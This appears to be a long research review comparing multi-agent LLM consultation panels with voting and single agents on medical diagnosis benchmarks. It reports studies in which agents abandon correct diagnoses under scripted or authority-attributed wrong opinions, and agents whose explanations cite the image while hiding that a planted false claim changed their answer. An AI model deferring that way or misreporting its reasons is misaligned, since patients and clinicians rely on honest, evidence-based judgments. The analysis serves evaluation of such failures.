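Even the committee's small gain may not come from consultation, since a judge, rather than a vote, decided its final answer. The evidence board helps separate the two effects because it has a judge but no exchange between agents. It gained 0.83 points, compared with the committee's 1.14. Letting the agents read one another and revise therefore gained about 0.3 points more than giving their pooled evidence to a judge, and it used over three-quarters more tokens. Ji and colleagues report no interval for this difference, but with intervals as wide as those in the table, it could easily be zero.

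They also tested judges directly, by applying different selection rules to the same 81,390 sets of eight independent answers. The sets came from 16,278 questions across MedXpertQA and four other benchmarks. A majority vote was right 63.82% of the time and a judge's first choice 69.04%. Combining the judge's ranking with the number of votes raised accuracy to nearly 71%. On MedXpertQA, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 7.9 points, about seven times the committee's advantage, even though no agent had revised its answer.

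The 7.9-point gain doesn't transfer directly to the committee experiment, because the stored answers came from prompts that assigned each attempt a different answer choice to consider, which probably gave the judge more varied answers. But the result shows that a judge alone can produce a larger gain than the committee did.

A judge does not always beat a vote. On questions where more than 62.5% but not all of the generated answers were right, replacing the vote with the judge's first choice lowered accuracy by 3.22 points. The judge's advantage also shrank as the number of independent answers grew, from 13.52 points with two answers to no measurable advantage with 14 or 16. A system that can generate many independent answers may therefore do as well with a plain vote.

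### Gains over one agent

The largest reported gain over a single agent comes from the Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC) framework, in which four doctor agents discuss a case under a supervisor agent. *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025) describes a test of MAC on 302 rare-disease cases, using GPT-4. At the first consultation, MAC's most likely diagnosis was right in 34.11% of cases, compared with 19.65% for GPT-4 alone, according to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*.

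MAC also outperformed self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. This is the more relevant comparison because self-consistency is a form of pooling. But MAC generated more output tokens than the methods it outperformed, and the comparison doesn't show how well self-consistency would have done with as many tokens.

A later study suggests that a panel adds less on these cases when the model is stronger. In *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Almasoud (2026) ran GPT-5.1 on the same 302 cases. One agent scored 48.5%, well above MAC's score with GPT-4, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because Almasoud gave half credit for a diagnosis in the right disease family. Three specialists who answered independently, with a chairman to combine their opinions, scored 49.8%. A chain of three doctors, each narrowing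 the previous one's list, scored 50.0%. These gains over one agent equal about four or five fully correct diagnoses out of 302, and Almasoud reports no confidence interval for them.

The remaining design did much worse. A proposer suggested a diagnosis, a critic had to look for evidence against it however strong the diagnosis was, the proposer defended it, and a judge decided. This system scored 27.3%, although the correct diagnosis appeared in its transcripts in 44.0% of cases. Evidently, a panel can reject a correct diagnosis when its rules require an objection. But none of the three designs is a consultation round in the usual sense, where several agents make independent diagnoses and then reconsider them after reading each other's.

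A study of surgery for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, comes closer. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used surgeon, anesthesiologist and neurologist agents to estimate each patient's risk of stroke, cerebral hemorrhage, paraplegia or coma after the operation. A supervisor ran the discussion until the three estimates were within 0.1 of each other or 17 rounds had passed, then averaged the estimates. The study compared this method with the surgeon agent working alone.

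In the table, the number before each arrow is the AUROC for the surgeon alone, and the number after it is the AUROC for the panel. "With statistics" means the agents also received a summary of how earlier patients with and without complications differed.

| Model and information | Internal validation (230 patients) | Later patients (120) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.703 → 0.784 | 0.717 → 0.753 |
| GPT-5 with statistics | 0.813 → 0.842 | 0.788 → 0.828 |
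| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.653 → 0.746 | 0.662 → 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with statistics | 0.772 → 0.800 | 0.815 → 0.801 |

The panel scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 30 complications in one group and 19 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. But the seven gains come from the same two groups of patients, so they aren't independent of each other.

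If the panel helps, averaging may be the reason. An average of three estimates varies less than one and takes more distinct values, which helps to rank patients who would otherwise tie, and AUROC measures only the ranking. Li and colleagues didn't test an average of three independent estimates. The statistics raised the surgeon's AUROC by more than the panel did, for both models and in both groups. A random forest, a prediction model built from many decision trees, scored 0.786 in internal validation without any language model.

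In *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes*, Lee, Wang and Yang (2025) gave agents 420 hospital notes, with the doctors' assessments and plans removed, and asked them whether each patient had heart failure, acute kidney injury or sepsis. Five specialist agents answered alone, and they read each other's reasoning only if fewer than four of them agreed. Most of the panel's decisions probably involved no exchange.

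The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.502 for the panel and 0.493 for the single agent. The panel got 900 of 1,260 individual decisions right, and the single agent got 894. For kidney injury, both got 280 of 420 right, because the panel found three more cases but also raised three more false alarms.

The panels took an average of 1.06 to 1.21 rounds to decide, depending on the condition and on whether the answer was right. Lee and colleagues count the independent assessments as round 1, so the agents can have consulted on at most about a fifth of the notes. On the rest, they only voted, and four of the five had to agree. The panel's small advantage over one agent is therefore weak evidence about the effect of consultation.

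*The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of the full assess-then-consult design. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each assessed 48 short written cases. Each model then reviewed all three analyses, including its own, and kept or revised its answer. A fourth model identified the majority among the final answers, which became the panel's decision.

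| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Panel after consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 45 | 46 | 34 | 47 |
| Correct diagnosis in top three | 47 | 48 | 47 | 48 |
| Correct urgency of care | 44 | 45 | 44 | 44 |

The panel's first-ranked diagnosis was correct much more often than the average model's, but in only one more case than the best model's. The panel judged the urgency of care correctly in one fewer case than the best model.

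Sorich and colleagues don't report a vote on the initial answers, but its possible range can be worked out from the individual scores. If a vote needs at least two of the three models to be right, it would have solved between 43 and all 48 cases, depending on how much the models' errors overlapped. If the errors were independent, the expected result would be 46.5. The panel solved 47 after consultation, and a simple vote might well have done the same.

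### Panels against a vote

*MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage over voting on a task related to diagnosis, finding errors in clinical notes such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Two agents check each note separately. If they disagree, a third agent reads the note and both agents' reasoning and confidence scores, then decides. The paper calls this debate, but the third agent acts as a judge, because the first two can't revise their answers.

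With GPT-4o-mini, this arrangement correctly classified 69.5% of notes as containing an error or not, compared with 65.3% for a vote. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scores were 71.3% and 69.3%. The gains were larger for finding the sentence that contained the error. On that task, GPT-4o-mini scored 53.5% with this arrangement and 47.4% with a vote, while Gemini scored 60.9% and 55.7%.

But another part of the paper casts doubt on the first of these results. GPT-4o-mini's decisions were right on 502 of the 725 notes where the first two agents agreed, and on 97 of the 200 where the third had to decide. Together these make 599 of 925, or 64.8%, slightly below the vote's 65.3%. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. Whether or not they do, 97 of 200 is a poor result for the deciding agent, because when two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and choosing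 between them at random would do as well. Decisions on the error's location may have benefited more, since there the third agent had more than two possible answers to consider.

In a broader comparison, *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025), voting did better than every panel on the main test of written medical questions. The study compared four multi-agent panels with several ways of prompting a single model. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, with a different model for images, and each test had about 200 questions. The table includes the best of the four panels on each multiple-choice test. In the single-agent and voting columns, the model was made to reason step by step before answering.

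| Multiple-choice test | One agent | Self-consistency vote | Best panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam questions) | 87.30% | 89.90% | 85.25% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 83.30% | 83.35% | 83.85% |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 73.40% | 74.50% | 75.90% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 68.95% | 69.55% | 77.10% |

On MedQA, the vote beat the best panel by 4.65 points. The differences on PubMedQA and PathVQA are too small to mean much with 200 questions. On radiology images, the best panel, MedAgents, beat the vote by 7.55 points, and a second framework, ColaCare, beat it by 4.5. Picking the best of four panels after seeing the results somewhat overstates the benefit of consultation, but the size of both leads suggests that these frameworks helped on radiology images.

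One possible explanation is that agents with different roles notice or describe different features of an image, whereas reasoning repeatedly in text about the same description would repeat the same oversight. Zhu and colleagues don't test this. Models trained specifically on medical images still did far better, reaching 89.05% on the radiology questions.

Lu and colleagues also found mixed results on hospital notes, where MedAgents beat a plain vote with only one of three underlying models. Whether a framework beats a vote can depend on the model and the kind of case, so a result on one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

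Zhu and colleagues also tested predictions from numerical patient records, the task most similar to the kidney injury study. They included ordinary prediction models trained on the hospital's data, but no vote. For predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database behind the kidney study, DeepSeek-V3 alone had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.335. The three panels scored between 0.336 and 0.353. AdaCare, a neural network designed for patient records, scored 0.819.

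The panels predicted which patients would return within 30 days better than DeepSeek-V3 alone, scoring 0.411 to 0.492 against 0.309. The highest panel score came from a mix of models from different vendors, so the extra models may explain part of the gain. AdaCare, the trained model, again beat the panels, at 0.688. With only 200 patients per task, all of these scores are rough, but the gap between AdaCare and the panels is too large to attribute to chance. A hospital with enough past records to train an ordinary model should probably start with that rather than a panel.

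### When repeated sampling gets as many calls

*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) comes closest to a medical comparison at equal compute. It uses 570 short cases for which physicians had listed the plausible diagnoses, usually about five per case. Recall here is the share of the physicians' diagnoses that the system also listed, and precision is the share of the system's diagnoses that the physicians also listed.

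The underlying model first creates five specialist agents suited to the case. They consider the patient's immediate needs and write independent lists of diagnoses, which the system merges. They then support, challenge and defend the entries over three exchanges, rank what remains, and check for dangerous conditions they may have missed. For comparison, Coburn and colleagues asked a single agent for its diagnoses 35 times, to match the 35 calls that five agents would make over seven stages, and combined the lists by majority vote. Both systems ran on Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

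The 35 samples, combined by vote, reached a recall of 0.537, a precision of 0.403 and an F1 score of 0.454. When the same model acted as a judge in place of the vote, recall fell to 0.499, precision rose to 0.447 and F1 was 0.465. The panel had a higher recall than either. This is the best evidence so far that a medical panel can do something that repeated sampling does not, but several features of the comparison make it hard to attribute the higher recall to the discussion.

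The budgets are only roughly equal. The stage with three exchanges needs 15 calls by itself, so the panel appears to make about 40 calls, not 35. Its later calls must also be longer, because the agents read the merged list and one another's arguments. Matching the budgets by tokens would have given the single agent more than 35 samples, though a few samples beyond 35 would probably have changed little.

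A bigger problem is that the two systems drew on different independent answers. The panel had five specialists examining the case from different angles, while the comparator used 35 answers to the same general question. Merging the specialists' first lists would probably have raised recall even if the specialists had then stopped. Coburn and colleagues report that only 11% of the correct diagnoses gained the panel's consensus during the challenges and defenses, averaged over four underlying models. The comparison still lacks a vote on the merged list before that stage begins.

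They ran a single specialist through all seven stages. Compared with asking the model once, recall fell by 5.44 points and precision rose by 10.74 points. So the stages alone don't raise recall, and the panel needs several agents to do that. But this test removes both the different perspectives and the discussion, so it can't show which mattered.

The panel helped most on cases where the single agent had done badly. In the hardest quarter, F1 rose from 0.212 to 0.363, and in the easiest quarter precision fell by 8.3 points. Coburn and colleagues conclude that discussion is most useful when a case is difficult. That is plausible, but they defined difficulty by the single agent's score. Some cases land in the hardest quarter because that one attempt was unlucky, and a second attempt by the same agent would also tend to score higher on them. The reverse happens in the easiest quarter. Some of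 the pattern would therefore appear even if the panel were no better than another attempt. Defining difficulty by a separate set of answers would avoid this.

The panel's measured gain depends heavily on the comparator, so the results are sorted by comparator. Each row shows the comparator's score before the arrow and the panel's score after it.

| Comparator | Study and measure | Result | Do agents revise after reading peers? |
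|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | MAC with GPT-4, first diagnosis | 19.65% → 34.11% | They discuss |
| One agent | Li and colleagues, AUROC, GPT-5 with statistics | 0.813 → 0.842 | Yes |
| One agent | Lee and colleagues, average F1 | 0.493 → 0.502 | On a minority of notes |
| One agent | Almasoud, three specialists and a chairman | 48.5% → 49.8% | No |
| Best member | Sorich and colleagues, first diagnosis | 46/48 → 47/48 | Yes |
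| Vote, fewer tokens | MAC against self-consistency | MAC higher | They discuss |
| Vote, fewer tokens | Ji and colleagues, open committee | 41.06% → 42.20% | Yes |
| Vote, fewer tokens | Ji and colleagues, evidence board | 41.06% → 41.89% | No |
| Vote, compute not matched | Ma and colleagues, error detection, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% → 69.5% | No |
| Vote, compute not matched | Zhu and colleagues, MedQA, best panel | 89.90% → 85.25% | They discuss |
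| Vote, compute not matched | Zhu and colleagues, radiology images, best panel | 69.55% → 77.10% | They discuss |
| Vote, similar number of calls | Coburn and colleagues, recall | 0.537 → higher | Yes |
| The same agents' first answers | Gordon and colleagues, AP of the majority vote | 0.202 → 0.190 | Yes |

No study in the table gives pooling the same agents, the same rule for choosing the answer and as much compute as the panel, so none shows that consultation improves overall diagnostic accuracy under those conditions. Gordon and colleagues used the same agents and the same rule, and pooling did slightly better even with less compute. Coburn and colleagues roughly matched the compute, and their panel still had higher recall. A developer could test all three conditions together by saving each agent's round 0 answer, using the consultation's token budget for more independent answers from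 the same agents, and applying one voting rule to both sets.

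## When agents change their minds, do they correct errors or spread them?

A consultation round can change a panel's accuracy only through the answers that agents revise. Some revisions correct an error and others abandon a correct answer. (Swapping one wrong diagnosis for another makes no difference to the score.) This gives a simple sum, in which both shares are of all answers:

accuracy after = accuracy before + share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

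Agreement can rise sharply while accuracy stays the same, because corrections and new errors can cancel out. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients. In round 0, all three are right about 45 patients, two are right about 25, one is right about 25, and none is right about 5. The majority vote and the average agent are both right 70% of the time. In round 1, every outvoted agent adopts the majority's answer. The panel is now unanimous about all 100 patients, up from 50. But 25 answers went from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, so the vote and the average agent are both still right 70% of the time.

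The panel is arguably worse off after the exchange. Its unanimous answers were right 90% of the time before (45 of 50) and are right 70% of the time now. It is unanimously wrong about 30 patients, up from 5. A clinician who reviewed only the split cases would have seen the other 25 patients before the exchange but would see none of them after it.

The more accurate an agent is, the more right answers it can lose by changing its mind. An agent that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers it could abandon for every wrong one it could correct. To break even, it must correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. Few studies publish counts of both kinds of change, and Gordon and colleagues' kidney study does not.

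### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that debate (their term for consultation rounds) leaves the expected probability of a correct answer unchanged under a simple model of how agents update their beliefs. Each agent has a fixed list of possible answers and gives each one a weight. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then draws an answer using those probabilities.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every panel member, including itself, that gave that answer.

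Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five give the correct answer. Adding 1 for each answer given makes the weights 9 and 6, and the probability is 9/15, which is still 0.6. If all five are right, it rises to 11/15, or 0.73, and if none are, it falls to 6/15, or 0.40. Weighted by how often they happen, the rises and falls cancel out, like a gambler's wins and losses in a fair game. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

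The agents still move toward agreement, because they give more weight to whichever answer is ahead by luck. This doesn't make the vote more accurate. In the five-agent example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round is right 67.5%. Accuracy drops slightly because the agents' answers are no longer independent.

The proof assumes that agents start with the same beliefs, choose from a fixed list of answers, and learn only how many colleagues chose each one. They never see their colleagues' reasons, and a right answer influences them exactly as much as a wrong one.

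Real consultations violate most of these assumptions. In the hip-operation example, agent C changed its answer because agent B had mentioned the ibuprofen, not because of how many agents gave each answer. If sound reasons persuade more often than unsound ones, right answers gain influence and accuracy should rise. But agents may also respond to fluent writing, a confident tone or a title such as "radiologist", which can favor right or wrong answers. Real agents can also propose a diagnosis that nobody had listed, differ in ability, or answer to a supervisor who makes the final decision. Correlated errors don't invalidate the result. In the example, the expected number of right answers is three out of five even if the agents tend to fail on the same patients, though this correlation makes the vote less accurate.

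The theorem implies that counting colleagues' answers isn't enough, and that a gain has to come from something that makes right answers more persuasive than wrong ones. I wouldn't read it as proof that consultation is useless. Choi and colleagues also tried changes to debate that help agents hold on to correct answers, and these did better than ordinary debate.

Their experiments included the professional medicine questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Five agents running on a small Qwen model scored 79.4% with a vote and 80.5% after two rounds of debate. With a small Llama model, the vote scored 82.0%, and accuracy fell to 78.7% after two rounds, 76.8% after three and 74.6% after five. A single Llama agent scored 74.4%. The theorem predicts roughly this fall to about the level of a single agent if the agents end up giving the same answers, because their average accuracy does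 not change and a vote among agents that all agree is no more accurate than one agent.

### Inside 14,400 consultations

Some of the researchers behind MedAgentBoard have since examined the discussions themselves. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built an auditing system, MedAgentAudit, and applied it to six panel designs, including MedAgents, ColaCare and MAC. They ran each design on six question sets, three with text and three with medical images, using four models per set. Each combination of design, model and set had 100 questions, for a total of 14,400 cases.

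The auditor was another language model, Gemini 3 Flash. At set points in each consultation, it read the discussion so far and judged whether particular failures had occurred. To list the possible failures, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label problems in 720 earlier transcripts, and two clinical experts merged the labels into ten types. Two experts then read 360 more transcripts and found no new types.

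To check the auditor, Zhu and colleagues selected 400 steps, 40 for each type of failure. The auditor had flagged half of the 400. Three clinicians judged each step without knowing the auditor's verdict, and their majority opinion was the standard. The auditor missed only six failures, but the clinicians rejected 48 of its 200 flags. The table shows seven of the ten types of failure.

| Failure | Cases in which the auditor found it | Sampled flags that clinicians confirmed |
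|---|---|---|
| Repeating initial views in discussion | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
| Specialist role without specialist reasoning | 42.73% | 12 of 20 |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| Contradicting an earlier round without new information | 18.53% | 16 of 20 |
| Stating facts that the case doesn't support | 16.63% | 13 of 20 |
| Ignoring contradictions between agents' reasons | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
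| Suppressing a correct minority view | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |

Authority bias means that the agent combining the opinions accepts a claim because of who made it, or because it is long and full of jargon, without checking it against the case. Clinicians confirmed about two-thirds of the 20 flags they reviewed, so the true rate may be nearer 19% than 29%, though the sample is small. They also agreed only moderately on what counts as authority bias.

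The auditor flagged 98.42% of cases, counting any case in which at least one agent, at any checked step, restated its view without adding information or correcting anything. Counted by step, the rate is 86.89%. A flag doesn't mean the consultation went wrong, because an agent that is right and repeats itself is also counted, and on the licensing exam questions most of these agents were right to begin with. But the finding does show that agents rarely used the discussion to go back to the case, which is the main thing a consultation offers beyond a vote.

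The distinction between cases and steps matters even more for authority bias. The rate was 35.30% at the first step where an agent combined the opinions, 63.23% at the second and 68.75% at the third, but only 28.76% of all cases contained the failure. Each case counts only once, even if the failure recurs, and few cases reach a third round. Suppose 1,000 cases reach the first such step and the auditor flags 350. The agents settle 950 cases and take 50 to another round, where the auditor flags 32, including 25 it had flagged before. The step rate rises from 35% to 64%, but the case rate is only 35.7%. The published case rate is even lower than the first-step rate, probably because it also covers designs that combine opinions only once, at the end. One of those designs, HealthcareAgent, had a rate of 10.6%.

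This makes the rise across rounds hard to interpret. It appears within MedAgents alone (42.4%, 69.6% and 72.1%), so mixing different designs is not the only cause. Longer discussion may make agents defer more to authority. But panels that stop when they agree take only disputed cases to a second or third round, and those cases may have been more prone to the failure from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same cases from one round to the next to separate these two explanations.

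By contrast, the 5.11% figure probably makes suppression of correct minorities look too rare, because the denominator includes all the cases in which the agents agreed from the start or the majority was right. When a correct minority exists, it may lose far more often, as it did in the MedXpertQA committees that Ji and colleagues tested.

In one pathology case, an agent chose the correct option but misread a specimen label in the image as a surgical clamp and described the picture as an operation. The other agents adopted this description, and the panel unanimously chose a wrong answer. Scoring the first answers would have shown no error in round 0, although the misreading that misled the panel had already occurred.

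Zhu and colleagues also compared each panel with the easiest baseline, a single call to the same model for a short answer to the same questions. The panels didn't reliably beat it. By my count of the published scores, they did better in 57 of 144 comparisons, tied in 17 and did worse in 70. On MedQA, where single models scored 81% to 94%, panels lost 16 of 24 comparisons and won six. On the much harder MedXpertQA, they won 13 and lost six. That fits the idea that accurate agents have more correct answers to lose, but the pattern is loose, since panels won 12 and lost nine on SLAKE, an image set on which single models scored 77% to 93%. With only 100 questions per comparison, many of these differences are noise.

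### The right answer for incompatible reasons

A panel can also agree on a correct answer without agreeing on why. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says that it stimulates beta-1 receptors, another that it blocks M2 receptors, and the third that it inhibits acetylcholinesterase. Only the second explanation is correct, but the vote shows only that all three agents recommend the drug.

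To measure this, Wang and Yang had three agents answer about 500 questions from each of two medical benchmarks, before and after one round of debate. They took the agents that gave the majority answer, split their reasoning into steps, and matched each step with the most similar step in another agent's reasoning. One program checked whether the matched steps contradicted each other, and another scored how close they were in meaning.

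| Benchmark | Contradictory step pairs | Similarity of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10.4% → 3.5% | 0.801 → 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench | 14.4% → 5.4% | 0.801 → 0.769 |

After debate, the agents contradicted each other less, but their reasoning also became less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. If debate had led the agents to a shared explanation, their reasoning should have become more similar.

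However, the fall in contradictions may not be real. After the debate, no two agents gave the same answer to about 15% of the questions. The measure excluded these questions, which were mostly harder. When Wang and Yang counted all of them as fully contradictory, the rates after debate were 18.2% and 18.8%, higher than for agents that answered independently. This assumption is deliberately harsh, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing questions. The drop in similarity was also tiny on MedQA, where the combined measure of alignment did not differ significantly from that of independent agents. The drop was clearer on MedThink-Bench, and clearer still in a smaller run of 100 questions with a Llama model. In the kidney study, the agents' wording became more alike after the exchange, so the illusion does not always occur when agents consult.

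Wang and Yang also tried a stricter form of debate. Each agent had to state a claim, name the medical fact behind it, and say whether it agreed with, disagreed with or wanted to extend a specific claim by a colleague. It could change its answer only after reading a better-supported claim or finding an error in its own reasoning. Similarity then rose from 0.835 to 0.912 on MedQA, while contradictions fell only slightly, from 11.7% to 9.8%. The format probably caused some of the rise, since agents that have to respond to one another's claims will repeat their wording. The similarity measure is also rough, correlating only weakly (0.26) with human ratings of 50 pairs of explanations.

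Even when agents give the same reasons, those reasons may be false. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, counted hallucinations in the agents' written reasoning, meaning claims that contradict the patient's record or medical references, or that no reference supports. They compared three panel designs with a single agent across four models and three tasks, for 36 comparisons in total. Hallucination showed no clear difference in 24 comparisons, fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, all with the other three models. Yet in 23 of the 36, the panel scored higher than the single agent on the task itself.

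More accurate answers did not always come with better-supported explanations. On exam questions, for example, using a panel of specialists with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reduced the share of claims that references refuted from 5.6% to 4.9%, but raised the share with no support from 14.7% to 17.4%. Both matter to a clinician who acts on a panel's explanation. Increasing the panels from three agents to seven had little effect, while replacing only the agent that wrote the final answer had a much larger one. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced a small Llama model in that role, the share of refuted claims fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the panel's other members contributed little on this measure.

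### When only the votes change

In most consultations, the reasons and the number of agents behind each diagnosis change together, so it is hard to tell which one changed an agent's mind. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated them by keeping the clinical findings fixed. Seven models were given 1,035 written cases, one piece of information at a time, and asked for a diagnosis. The model then read somebody else's opinion, which contained no new finding, and could keep its diagnosis, change it or decline to give one. Each test used a single model reading about clinicians, not a panel of agents, but agents in a consultation round also read another opinion and decide whether to revise their own.

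Fang and colleagues gave seven models wrong diagnoses, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors with no medical training. GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and withdrew another 43 after the clinicians' advice, compared with 15 replaced and 5 withdrawn after the neighbors'. In 88% of its switches to a wrong diagnosis after the clinicians' advice, it chose the one they had suggested. All seven models were 4.6 to 38.2 points less accurate after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbors'. The four models trained for medicine included the most easily swayed.

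Trusting clinicians more than neighbors can make sense, but these clinicians didn't explain their view, and the models had already seen all the evidence. Some of the difference also came from other changes in the wording. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini's gap was 6.9 points.

Fang and colleagues then described a group of five clinicians divided between the correct diagnosis and a wrong one. The table shows the final accuracy, in percent, in a version of the test that kept the earlier conversation identical.

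| What the model read | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | Med42-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong diagnosis | 59.4 | 41.9 | 9.8 |
| Both diagnoses, no votes | 82.9 | 49.9 | 66.1 |
| 1 of 5 clinicians correct | 62.4 | 43.4 | 20.1 |
| 2 of 5 clinicians correct | 74.4 | 46.9 | 45.0 |
| 3 of 5 clinicians correct | 83.2 | 49.9 | 83.8 |
| 4 of 5 clinicians correct | 90.0 | 55.7 | 91.6 |

Accuracy rises with every additional vote for the correct diagnosis, even though the case is the same. Med42-8B, a small medical model, comes close to following the majority. GPT-5-mini relies on the votes less, but its accuracy still falls by 20 points when it is told that four of the five clinicians favor the wrong diagnosis.

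In the row without votes, GPT-5-mini saw both diagnoses side by side and chose the correct one 82.9% of the time, compared with about 76% when it had to come up with a diagnosis unaided. A colleague can therefore help by mentioning a possibility that the agent hadn't thought of, which a vote on the first answers can't do. The comparison somewhat overstates this benefit, because the model had only two candidates to weigh and one of them was always right.

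Whether the clinicians spoke separately also mattered for Qwen3.8-27B. When four of the five were wrong, it scored 46.0% after reading a one-sentence summary of the votes and 63.8% after reading five separate statements. GPT-5-mini's score hardly changed. The accuracy figures are probably too high, since two physicians who checked a sample confirmed only 69% of the diagnoses that the automatic judge had accepted as matches. This should affect the comparisons less than the figures themselves.

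Other agents' answers can have a similar effect. *Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026) compared a Gemini agent's answers alone with its answers after seeing two scripted colleagues give the same wrong answer without reasons. The agent adopted their answer on 15 of 40 medical exam questions, including 12 it had answered correctly alone. A single colleague's wrong answer had no effect in 20 cases.

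The effect was larger for chest X-rays. The agent had to say whether a finding was present, and two simulated radiologists gave the wrong answer. On 35 images, the agent was wrong on 40% to 46% when alone and on 97% to 100% after seeing the radiologists' answers. These images came from only ten patients, but the result was similar on 91 images from another hospital, where the error rate rose from 43% to 90%. The high error rates when the agent was alone suggest that it was uncertain about many of these images, which would make it easier to sway. Both Gemini models in the study were also well behind the best available in 2026.

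Framing the discussion as a critical review made the agent much less likely to adopt its colleagues' wrong answer. On 120 hard exam questions, it did so 12% of the time with this prompt, compared with 64% with the ordinary prompt. The colleagues in this test were always wrong, so the results don't show how many useful corrections the same instruction would have blocked.

### Telling persuasion from conformity

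Consultation works as intended when an agent changes its mind after reading a better argument. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a patient who developed pneumonia after a week in hospital following a stroke. All eight of the model's answers gave the cause as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause outside hospital, and none took the length of the stay into account. After the model read documents retrieved to challenge that answer, all eight changed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, which was correct. On a question about antibodies, the model considered a challenge and kept its answer all eight times. These two examples were selected, but they show what a good round would look like. Zhu and colleagues also found that a reviewer agent usefully objected that 30 attempts at inserting a breathing tube might be too few to dismiss the two that had gone into the esophagus.

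Even following the majority can be reasonable. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. When both colleagues disagree with an agent, they will be right 70% of the time, so the agent becomes more accurate by switching to their answer. But the switch doesn't make the panel more accurate than a majority vote, which already counted both colleagues' answers. If the agents all run on the same model and share its errors, the colleagues' agreement is also weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

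To show that evidence persuades agents, a study therefore has to vary the reasons while keeping the votes fixed, and use both right and wrong advice. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* comes fairly close. The researchers inserted a hint about the right or wrong area of medicine at a point where the doctor agent's diagnosis was shifting. Without a hint, the agent diagnosed 50% of 50 cases correctly. A correct hint raised this to 56%, or to 60% if it came with reasons. A wrong hint lowered it to 48% with or without reasons. Adding reasons made only the correct hint more effective, as one would hope, but the difference was two patients. In a further 25 cases, wrong hints given during the conversation with the patient reduced accuracy much more, from 60% to 32%.

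Cajas Ordóñez et al. found that reasons can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. The agent adopted a wrong answer more often when its colleagues tied it to details of the case than when they gave generic reasons. The difference was 12 points on one set of exam questions, 10 on another, and 3 on radiology reports, where it could be due to chance. So an agent that changes its answer in response to a specific argument doesn't necessarily improve it, because the argument may be unsound and the agent may not be able to tell.

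An agent's explanation is a poor guide to why it changed its answer. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), researchers gave agents false claims about images the agents had already described. Agents that accepted a false claim almost never mentioned that it conflicted with their earlier reading. None did in ten of the 11 groups of cases, and two of 13 did in the other group. They usually cited the image as the basis for the new answer. One agent had reported that both sides of the diaphragm had a normal dome shape. After reading the false claim, it reported that the dome shape was gone. Someone who read only the second report would think the agent had looked again and found new evidence.

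A more reliable check is to ask the agent the same question again without showing it the other agents' answers, and see whether it still gives its new answer. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues used this check on the 35 X-rays to detect answers that depended on the other agents. It caught 79% of the cases in which an agent had adopted the wrong reading because of the others, and wrongly flagged 13% of the rest, compared with 94% for a monitor that read only the discussion. But the check doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, because an agent that had learned something true from another agent would also return to its old answer once that agent's message was removed.

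How much an agent gains from criticism seems to depend on the model. Jang and colleagues showed each model which claims in its own reasoning were false and asked it to try again. GPT-5.4-mini then made 53% fewer claims that references refuted, and it was the only model that hallucinated less in panels. The small Llama model showed no measurable improvement, and it had hallucinated more in panels. Four models are too few to establish a causal link between using criticism and hallucinating less in panels. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash also fits the pattern less well, since it used the criticism but still made more unsupported claims in panels. Real consultation is harder than this test, because nobody tells the agent which of its colleagues' objections are correct.

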